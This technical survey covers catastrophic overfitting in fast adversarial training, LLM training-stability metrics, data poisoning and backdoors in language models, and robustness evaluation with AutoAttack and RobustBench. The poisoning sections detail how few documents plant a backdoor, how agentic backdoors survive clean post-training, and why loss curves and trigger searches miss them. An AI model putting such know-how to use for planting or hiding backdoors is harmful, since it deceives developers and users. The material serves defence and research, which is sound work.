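1. After every epoch, attack 1,000 validation images with PGD-10 and record the accuracy of the current weights.
2. Subtract this accuracy from the highest one so far to get the deficit.
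3. If the deficit is more than 8 percentage points, replace all the current weights with their moving average and continue training.
4. Allow at least three epochs between resets and no more than five resets in a run.

If the best validation accuracy so far is 54% and the latest is 44%, the guard resets the weights because accuracy has fallen 10 points. The average usually scores somewhat below the earlier best, so without the three-epoch wait the guard could immediately reset the weights again.

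The reset has to cover the whole network because the damage is spread across it. In one collapsed network, Pan restored only the one-fifth of weight arrays that accounted for most of the change. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse.

Pan chose the threshold after looking at the runs. In 600 epochs of healthy training the deficit never exceeded 6.5 points, and in the first abnormal epoch of each collapse it was at least 9.6. Setting the threshold too high is much riskier than setting it too low. With a threshold of 10 points, the guard missed the first abnormal epoch of one run and reset the weights an epoch later, after the average was already damaged. That run finished at 7.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% for the same seed with a threshold of 8. Lowering the threshold to 3 points caused unnecessary resets but reduced accuracy only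 slightly.

The guard needs a training method whose average stays robust. Pan built one that starts each attack from a random point and penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for this method and plain FGSM.

| Training | Remedy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Pan's method | None | About 50.7% in two runs; 7.6% and 7.5% in the others |
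| Pan's method | Guard, 8-point threshold | 50.2%, 50.4%, 50.6%, 50.6% |
| Pan's method | One reset, always at epoch 18 | 50.0% |
| Pan's method | Continuous weak pull towards the average | 50.5%, 50.3%, 50.4%, 7.1%, 50.1% |
| Pan's method | Continuous strong pull | 8.2% |
| Plain FGSM | Guard | 38.3% |
| Plain FGSM | Continuous pull | 0.0% |

The reset at epoch 18 used a seed with which training was known to collapse soon afterwards. The success of the reset suggests that it causes the recovery and that the deficit only determines when to reset.

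The four guarded runs are weaker evidence for the guard than they look, because it acted in only one of them. In the run with the third seed, it reset the weights three or four times (the paper gives both figures). The second and third seeds had both collapsed without the guard, but the guarded run with the second seed never triggered a reset, so something else must explain why it survived. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run changes its random numbers, and therefore which seeds collapse.

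The guard would probably have missed the second seed's collapse anyway. At the end of that unguarded run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 was still 59.2%, while test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution. But the two PGD attacks differ in length, so the gap between their figures could also come from gradient masking strong enough to defeat the 10-step attack.

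Pan acknowledges that no collapses in four runs is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The appendix also describes a run, separate from the four main ones, that collapsed five times in 31 epochs and finished at about 7.5% after using up its resets. That run conflicts with the paper's claim that the guard removed the collapse in every run.

On plain FGSM, the guard did no better than keeping the moving average alone, which had already reached 37.3% in Pan and Yao's benchmark. Without a limit, the guard reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself losing robustness.

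Pan's paper is a single-author preprint, and its datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet) all contain small images. The guard never acted in the seven main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so the high scores there come from the training method. Nobody has yet shown that the guard works on large images or with other training methods.

### Comparing the warning signals

A useful warning of collapse has to come early enough to act on, and measuring it must not take so much computation that PGD training would be the better choice. Researchers have tested four main kinds of signal.

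The simplest warning sign is the gap between accuracy under a weak attack and accuracy under a strong one. The gap is large after a collapse, but it is a poor warning because Pan also found gaps of 15 points between FGSM and PGD accuracy in healthy runs. Pan also looked for early changes in the variance and autocorrelation of the benchmark's accuracy curves, which gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapsed runs. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) measured how far a many-step attack moved each image. This distance fell together with robust accuracy, even when the attack had only two steps, so the drop helps to detect a collapse but doesn't clearly precede it.

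Gradient alignment measures how much the direction of the most damaging change varies near an image. An earlier measure, GradAlign, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point nearby, which takes an extra backward pass. Teymourian and colleagues proposed PertAlign, which compares the gradient where the training attack starts with the gradient where it ends:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x'+\delta, y)\big)$$

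Here $x'$ is the starting point and $\delta$ is the attack's step. PertAlign needs almost no extra computation, because training already computes the first gradient to build the attack and nearly all of the second to update the weights. PertAlign is near 1 where the loss is close to linear, because the two gradients point the same way. It falls where the loss curves sharply, because the gradient changes direction during the step, and this curvature also makes a single step unreliable.

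A third signal is the share of attacks that lower the loss from its starting value instead of raising it. Researchers call the resulting images abnormal adversarial examples. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* links them closely to the start of the collapse and argues that training on them distorts the network further, which produces more of them.

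Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure how concentrated the gradient is with the ratio $(\lVert g\rVert_1/\lVert g\rVert_2)^2$, which equals the number of pixel values if all of them matter equally and 1 if only one matters. They report that low ratios accompany the collapse, and that the collapse occurred when they limited the change to each pixel but not when they limited the overall length of the perturbation. However, the two attacks also differed in strength. A limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation about 14 times longer than the overall limit they used, so the weaker attack, rather than the type of limit, may have prevented the collapse.

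The table compares the signals whose timing researchers have reported.

| Signal | Source | Time resolution | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Pan | Epoch | Also large in healthy runs |
| Gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy | Teymourian and colleagues | Batch | Visible from about batch 3,825 |
| PertAlign and GradAlign | Teymourian and colleagues | Batch | Begin to fall at about batch 3,775 |
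| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | Pan | 50 batches | Falls over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse |
| Attacks that lower the loss | Teymourian and colleagues | Batch | Increase after the accuracies diverge |
| Attacks that lower the loss | *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* | Epoch and batch | Some present one epoch before the collapse |

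Pan says the collapse can't be predicted, while Teymourian and colleagues say PertAlign predicts it reliably. Much of this disagreement comes from how often measurements are taken. Pan's claim is about measurements taken once per epoch, or every 383 batches. A decline that lasts 200 to 300 batches can begin after one measurement and end in collapse before the next. With more frequent measurements, both papers found that alignment falls before the collapse. They differ on how long before the collapse the decline begins, but they used different measures of alignment and different training settings.

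The two accounts of backfiring attacks also conflict less than they seem to. A few such attacks could occur an epoch before the collapse, with the sharp increase coming only once it is under way. The perturbation sizes also differed, at 16/255 in the thesis and 8/255 in *SORA*. Whichever explanation holds, a few early cases would be a weak warning sign.

Teymourian and colleagues tracked PertAlign across several datasets, network types and training methods, and found that PertAlign fell whenever robustness collapsed. In one run, both fell, recovered and fell again. But they measured the 50-batch lead in only one run, and they don't give an alarm threshold or a false alarm rate. Pan's results include a possible counterexample. In the run whose validation accuracy stayed high, the cosine between the attack directions was still 0.85 at the end of training. This cosine is a different measure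 from PertAlign, but it suggests that a collapse can occur without a fall in alignment.

*SORA* uses a closely related measure of curvature to prevent the collapse rather than just detect it. It takes smaller attack steps when the loss becomes more curved, and also varies the step size at random. On PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, this gave 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM, which adds extra noise, and AAER, which penalises backfiring attacks, both work on CIFAR-10 but scored only 1.9% on PathMNIST with their published settings, so a training method that has never collapsed on one dataset still needs monitoring on another. After tuning, N-FGSM and AAER reached 37.1% and 32.6% under the weaker PGD-10 attack, compared with 45.6% for SORA. The N-FGSM settings that worked best on PathMNIST lowered its PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

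An engineer can compute PertAlign at every batch and, whenever it drops sharply, run a many-step attack on a few hundred held-out images. PertAlign can stay high during a collapse, and PGD-10 can fail to detect one, so the finished checkpoint still needs a stronger test such as AutoAttack.

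## Poisoned training data and the signals of an unstable run

A failed training run can waste weeks of computation, so developers of large language models monitor a few metrics during training to notice when a run is becoming unstable. These metrics are much less useful for detecting data poisoning, because an attacker can plant a backdoor without visibly changing any of them.

### What the signals measure

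A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, treats loss spikes, the gradient norm and the parameter norm as the key signs of stability. Engineers can also log the model's internal scores, called logits, and three other signals during reinforcement learning.

| Signal | What it measures | What an unusual value may indicate |
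|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Error in predicting the current batch | Damaged data or oversized updates |
| Gradient norm | Overall size of the gradient | An unusual batch or an oversized update |
| Parameter norm | Overall size of the weights | Weights growing without limit |
| Attention logits | Scores that set how much each token draws on the others | Attention fixed on a few tokens |
| Output logits | Scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token | Drift that causes rounding errors |
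| Reward | Score given to the model's answers | A faulty reward, if independent test results fall as it rises |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over possible answers | Loss of variety, if it drops sharply |
| Divergence from the starting model | Change in the answers' probabilities | Lost skills or exploitation of a faulty reward |

A loss spike is a sharp, temporary rise in the training loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, detects spikes by comparing the loss $y_t$ at step $t$ with its recent median $m_t$:

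$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\;\text{MAD}_t}$$

$\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance of recent losses from their running median, over a trailing window 1% as long as the run. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations are normally distributed. A spike begins when $z_t$ exceeds 5 and ends when it has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one spike, the largest model's loss reached 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89. This rise was about 15 times the usual fluctuation, so the usual fluctuation was about 0.012.

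How long a spike lasts matters more than whether one occurs. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes the training of a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push benchmark results close to random guessing. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a pair of biological models, tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage.

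An automatic monitor on the largest K2-Horizon model restarted training from a saved checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Fixed thresholds like these need resetting when the data change, because the loss can rise even when nothing is wrong. The average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 in this way when the team switched to a new mix of training data and restarted the optimizer.

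The gradient norm gives little advance warning of a spike. In the largest K2-Horizon model, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike. Earlier rises had no measurable effect, and the late rise may already be part of the spike. The number of alarms also depends on how the training program clips (limits) large gradients. Over 4,500 steps in *CAST* (2026), the gradient norm exceeded twice its recent median once with the paper's own clipping method and 422 times with another.

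### Growing logits

Attention and output logits can grow for a long time before they affect the loss. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced both problems in small models by raising the learning rate, which made them much easier to study. They still affect large runs. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), the developers of the Kimi K2 language model identified spikes in certain attention logits as the main cause of its instability and introduced a clipping method to control them.

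The harm from large output logits is harder to explain, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) traces the harm to rounding. Many training programs use a 16-bit number format that stores large values coarsely. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers, so logits of 300 and 301 both become 300. The second token should be 2.7 times as likely as the first, but the model treats them as equally likely.

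Chen and colleagues trained two models with 404 million weights each at different learning rates. Their losses were almost the same for most of the run, until the loss of the model with the higher learning rate rose and never recovered. In a smaller model, calculating the output layer with 32-bit numbers prevented this failure, even though the logits still grew. An engineer who logs output logits can therefore see the risk while the loss still looks normal.

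### Signals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, receives a reward for each, and learns to give well-rewarded answers more often. A rising reward is weak evidence of improvement, because the model may have learned to exploit a faulty scoring rule. Engineers therefore also track entropy and the divergence from the starting model. If $\pi(a)$ is the current probability of answer $a$ and $\pi_0(a)$ its starting probability, these are

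$$H=-\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a),\qquad D=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Suppose a model starts out choosing equally between two answers and ends up choosing one of them 99% of the time. Its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06, and its divergence from its starting distribution rises from 0 to 0.64. This is fine if the favored answer is right, but if it is wrong, the model now tries the other so rarely that training may never correct the mistake.

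Entropy collapse is an abrupt loss of variety in a model's outputs. It occurred in the smallest K2-Horizon model when the team applied its mathematics training to a late checkpoint. The team responded by alternating between mathematics and coding tasks.

All three signals can look healthy if someone has tampered with the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied attackers who reverse some of the human preferences used to train a reward model. The reward model then scores worse answers higher when a trigger is present, so the language model gets more reward for producing them.

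### Which curves poisoning moves

An attacker may want to damage a model generally, harm its performance for one group or topic, or plant a backdoor, and each kind of attack leaves different traces.

| Aim | Overall loss and clean accuracy | Results for the targeted group or topic | Results with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Worse | Worse | No trigger needed |
| Harm to one group or topic | Almost unchanged if the target is small | Worse | No trigger needed |
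| Backdoor | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Attacker's chosen behaviour |

General damage is the easiest to measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the data had been corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on clean held-out text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

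$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $\epsilon$ is here the poisoned share of the data, not a perturbation size. Halder and colleagues prove that $a$ should generally be 2 if the loss changes smoothly with $\epsilon$ and the clean model sits at a minimum of its loss. Small shifts in the weights then cost very little. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a developer can't assume that a little poison does negligible damage.

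A 5% rise in perplexity raises the loss by only about 0.05, far less than the 0.22 rise when K2-Horizon's data mix changed. The training curve alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause. Finding it also requires clean test data and a similar model trained on clean data for comparison.

The loss and the overall false alarm rate may not reveal poisoning aimed at one group, because they average over all groups. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), poisoning made a detector of harmful requests flag every harmless coding request in one test set but none of the general queries in another.

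The effect may also weaken during later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text that favoured one of two competing entities. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, a 65-million-parameter model chose the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model. After instruction tuning, the gap shrank from 18.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Models about ten to twenty times larger kept less than 15% of the original effect.

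### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier experiments with poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. On that assumption, larger models should be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study led by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

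The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, with about 20 training tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. They trained each configuration with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, using three seeds for each count, which made 72 models. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

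The attack worked on every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. Poisoning 0.1% of the data, the share used in earlier research, would require about 600 times as much text.

The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and when the team fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, and the models still behaved normally without the trigger.

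These were simple behaviours in models much smaller than the leading ones, and more complex behaviours may require more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

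Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through the whole training process. Their backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command when the trigger was present. They trained three models, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. In testing, they gave the agents 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced a harmful command.

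| Model size | Trigger that can occur in ordinary requests | Rare trigger that the attacker must insert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three model sizes trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger models were more susceptible to it. Without the trigger, at most 0.06% of outputs contained the harmful command. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

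The timing of a test also matters, because an evaluator who tested only the pretrained checkpoint would have missed most of the problem. The attack had little success straight after pretraining because the models had not yet learned the conversation format the agents use. Once the largest model had learned that format, the attack's success rate with the ordinary trigger reached 92.0%, and two further stages of clean training barely changed that rate.

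Hu and colleagues also tested the rare trigger at lower poison rates. With one seed, success on the largest model fell from 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. The last two figures correspond to about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, so the small rise could easily be chance. The seed also made a large difference. At 0.1%, the average over three seeds was only 10.5%, so the other two seeds must have averaged less than 6%.

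Developers can't rely on later training with clean data to remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests gave an attack success rate above 90% with the trigger and near zero without it. Later training on clean preference data deactivated that backdoor, but Hu and colleagues found that a similar stage had almost no effect on their backdoor.

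### Why the loss curve misses a backdoor

A backdoor can leave the loss curve unchanged because the poison is a tiny share of each batch. The largest K2-Horizon model used about 34 million tokens per step in its first phase, while a poisoned document in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. Even if the loss on each of those tokens were 10 points above normal, the document would raise the loss of such a batch by only about 0.0005. The loss usually fluctuated by about 0.012, so a batch would need about 120 such documents for its loss to count as a spike.

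Clean accuracy can stay the same because the trigger rarely or never appears in clean data. A model can learn the extra behaviour without changing its answers to other inputs, so learning it doesn't raise the loss on clean training or test data.

### Finding poisoned data and backdoored models

The most direct test for a backdoor is to add a suspected trigger to many prompts and compare the outputs with those for the same prompts without it. Even with the right trigger, a negative result is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. If the trigger activates the backdoor on 1.4% of prompts, a test on 100 prompts has about a 24% chance of missing it.

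Guessing the trigger is even harder. Similar phrases rarely activated the language-switching backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, while *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could also activate the backdoors it studied. Evaluators should therefore test variations of a suspected trigger, but even a close guess may not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for generating candidate triggers. For one backdoored model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them activated the backdoor.

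Data provenance, a record of where each document came from, lets developers exclude untrusted sources and trace suspicious text. Hu and colleagues recommend treating it as part of a model's security, because filters alone would have to catch almost every poisoned document. A filter that removed 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents would leave 250, and Souly and colleagues found that 250 were enough to create a simple backdoor.

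Another approach looks for training examples with unusual gradients. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculate the gradient of the model's output layer for one example at a time and measure how evenly its size is spread over 16 independent directions. If $p_j$ is the share in direction $j$, the score is

$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j$$

A score near 0 means one direction dominates the gradient, and a score of 1 means the gradient is spread evenly across directions. Poisoned examples tend to score higher, perhaps because the model learns both the ordinary task and the trigger from them. The program sets its threshold in the gap between the low and high scores.

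Influence scores instead estimate how much each training example changes the model's predictions on clean validation data. The table compares these two methods with one that examines the finished model's weights.

| Method | Source | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of each example's gradient | Zhao and colleagues | All poisoned examples in 16 tests | About 0.02% to 10% of clean examples |
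| Influence on clean validation data | *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) | 87–89% of poisoned examples, among the top fifth of scores | Three times as many when keeping the top half |
| Comparison with the weights of clean models | *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) | All 50 backdoored models in one experiment | 0 of 6 clean models after a correction |

The false alarm rates for gradient spread can be calculated from the published detection scores and the 10% share of poisoned examples. When poison is rare, false alarms at these rates could overwhelm an investigation. In a set of one million examples with 250 poisoned ones, a 10% false alarm rate would flag about 100,000 clean examples. Even a 0.02% rate would flag about 200, almost as many as the poisoned ones.

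The attacks in these tests all added the same misleading sentence to the model's answers, which may be easier to detect than a subtler change. Zhao and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to pretraining.

Influence scores have a similar weakness with subtle poison. They vary during training, and *f-INE* (2025) shows that averaging them can hide the effect. A method based on averages scored one example, which gave a politician's life story a negative slant, at 0.04, close to zero. *f-INE* compared the full distributions over 100 checkpoints and scored the same example at 2.64, which identified it as poisoned.

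A backdoor may also leave traces in a model's internal representations, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from control prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. But the researchers knew the triggers, and a developer searching for an unknown backdoor would not. Some internal features that detected the trigger did not control the resulting behaviour, so removing them would not necessarily remove the backdoor.

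Developers can also train a reference model on a trusted subset of the data and compare it with the full model. Differences in behaviour may come from data outside the subset, but they can also come from the random seed or the smaller amount of data. Training several clean reference models shows how much difference to expect without any poison.

The training recipe has to match as well. The original version of the method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* raised false alarms on two of the six clean models because they had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate as high as 39%.

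### Telling an attack from an accident

Most loss spikes have causes other than an attack, and the number of spikes can vary widely between models trained on the same data. The K2-Horizon models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights trained on identical batches in the same order, but the smaller had 509 spikes and the larger had 105, including those in parts of the run that the team later discarded. Two other models in the family also shared their batches, and had 226 and 33 spikes. If tampered documents alone caused the spikes, models trained on the same batches should have had similar numbers.

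Faulty data is one common cause of spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that many batches where spikes occurred contained long runs of repeated text, and that removing such text made spikes less frequent. But a repeated sequence could cause a spike in a large model and not in a small one, or stop causing one after the data was shuffled. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces some spikes to sequences of a single repeated token, and others to duplicates that a sorting step had placed at regular intervals.

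The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also cause loss spikes without unusual data. The widely used Adam optimizer divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that this measure shrank before each of seven spikes in a small model. The updates then became too large for the curvature of the loss, and the loss jumped.

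Engineers can start an investigation with the batch from the step where the loss spiked. The tool *TokenSmith* (2025) extracts batches by step number, so they can look for repeated, damaged or unfamiliar text and check its source. They can then retrain from an earlier checkpoint on the same batches, once unchanged and once without the suspicious documents. If the spike disappears only when those documents are removed, they probably contributed to it.

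One replay is not enough to tell whether a bad batch caused a spike. In the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss spiked near step 199,540 in five of six attempts that started from a nearby checkpoint, but the run passed the same point without a spike when it started about 3,500 steps earlier. The weights and optimizer therefore seem to have mattered at least as much as the batch. Chen and colleagues similarly found that skipping the batch that set off a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed further spikes.

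Even clear evidence that certain documents caused a spike doesn't show that someone planted them, because a faulty web scraper can produce thousands of repeated passages just as an attacker can. Tampering is more likely if documents from apparently unrelated sources contain the same unusual phrase followed by the same unwanted behaviour, or if provenance records show that someone edited the pages shortly before the developer collected them. The developer should remove such documents before resuming training, because returning to an earlier checkpoint and replaying the same data would train the model on them again.

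## Building attacks into the tests

A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker tried hard, and strong attacks take too much computation to run on every checkpoint. Developers can therefore test in four stages.

| Stage | When | What a good result supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack, such as PGD-10 | Every validation | Choosing between checkpoints of one run | A collapse that the attack misses |
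| Strong ensemble of attacks, such as AutoAttack | Chosen checkpoint | Comparison with other models under the same threat model | An attack designed for this model |
| Attacks not used in training | Chosen checkpoint | Resistance to more than the training attack | Kinds of alteration that nobody tried |
| Adaptive attacks | Complete system, before release | Resistance to attackers who know the defence | A more skilled attacker |

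Random testing can't replace these stages. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately.

The low-compute attack only has to rank checkpoints, but it sometimes fails to. PGD-10 did not reveal the collapse of one of Pan's networks, although AutoAttack did.

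Testing with attacks that weren't used in training shows whether the network learned to resist one kind of change or several. For example, if a CIFAR-10 network was trained against changes of at most 8/255 per colour value, an attacker limited only by the perturbation's overall length could put the whole change into one value. With a length limit of 0.5, that value could move by half its range, about 16 times what the training attack allowed. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between types of perturbation in ten robust models. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack that succeeds outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute the defence's claim, though it may show that the defence has limited practical use.

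### AutoAttack

Many published defences looked strong because their developers had tested them with badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size, runs for 100 steps on the usual cross-entropy loss.
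- Targeted APGD uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes and 100 steps for each.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

An image that withstands all four attacks has been through 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 queries, compared with ten steps in PGD-10. The nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only the nine that the model scores highest out of 99 wrong classes on CIFAR-100.

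PGD can fail because its step size is fixed. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, which explore the whole permitted region, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the highest loss hasn't risen since the last check and it didn't halve the step size then. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

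The usual loss can also fail. Suppose the correct class has a logit 110 above every other class. The other classes then have probabilities of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't move. Dividing all the logits by 10 would leave every answer unchanged but restore the gradient. Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

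$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. When the correct class has the highest logit, the loss is −0.5 whether the top three logits are 110, 0 and −110 or 11, 0 and −11. Targeted APGD uses a variant of this formula that replaces the runner-up with a chosen wrong class.

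AutoAttack applies a worst-case rule to each image:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta_i^{a})=y_i\big]$$

where $a$ runs over the four attacks and $\delta_i^a$ is the perturbation that attack $a$ finds for image $i$. The model gets credit for an image only if it answers correctly under all four. The table gives accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested, with ε close to 8/255.

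| Defence | No attack | APGD | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.8% | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
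| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

APGD, FAB and Square Attack can each fail almost completely. For example, APGD barely affected neural level sets, and FAB had no effect on k-winners-take-all. Targeted APGD was the most reliable. Accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy is lower under the combined attacks than under the best single attack because different attacks succeeded on different images.

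For 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Researchers still use it as a standard. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran it on 1,024 validation images per model.

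### RobustBench and the current leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard also shows the lower accuracy and ranks the model by it. In early April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led on CIFAR-10, with 73.71% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network by Wang and colleagues led on CIFAR-100, with 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy.

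*MeanSparse* (2024) seemed to improve on both leaders. The method adds an operator to a trained network to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average. The table compares three networks with and without the operator.

| Network | Without MeanSparse, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
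| Another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

AutoAttack showed a gain of 1 to 2 points each time. Under an attack adapted to the operator, the gain disappeared and all three networks were slightly less robust than they were without the operator. *MeanSparse* also reported a gain under 50-step PGD, but that was weak confirmation because PGD and APGD both depend on gradients that pass through the added operator.

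RobustBench describes adaptive evaluations as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. It therefore restricts the kinds of model it accepts, so that a standard attack can estimate their robustness accurately. Even so, adapted attacks have lowered several of its scores.

The leaderboard shows each network's clean accuracy but not what the network would have scored after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinarily trained ones. The robust models' clean accuracy averaged 4 to 14 percentage points lower where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, depending on the dataset and threat model. A developer can measure this loss directly by running the same tests on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Bunzel calls the larger MeanSparse network the most robust on CIFAR-10, but it ranks first only by AutoAttack score.

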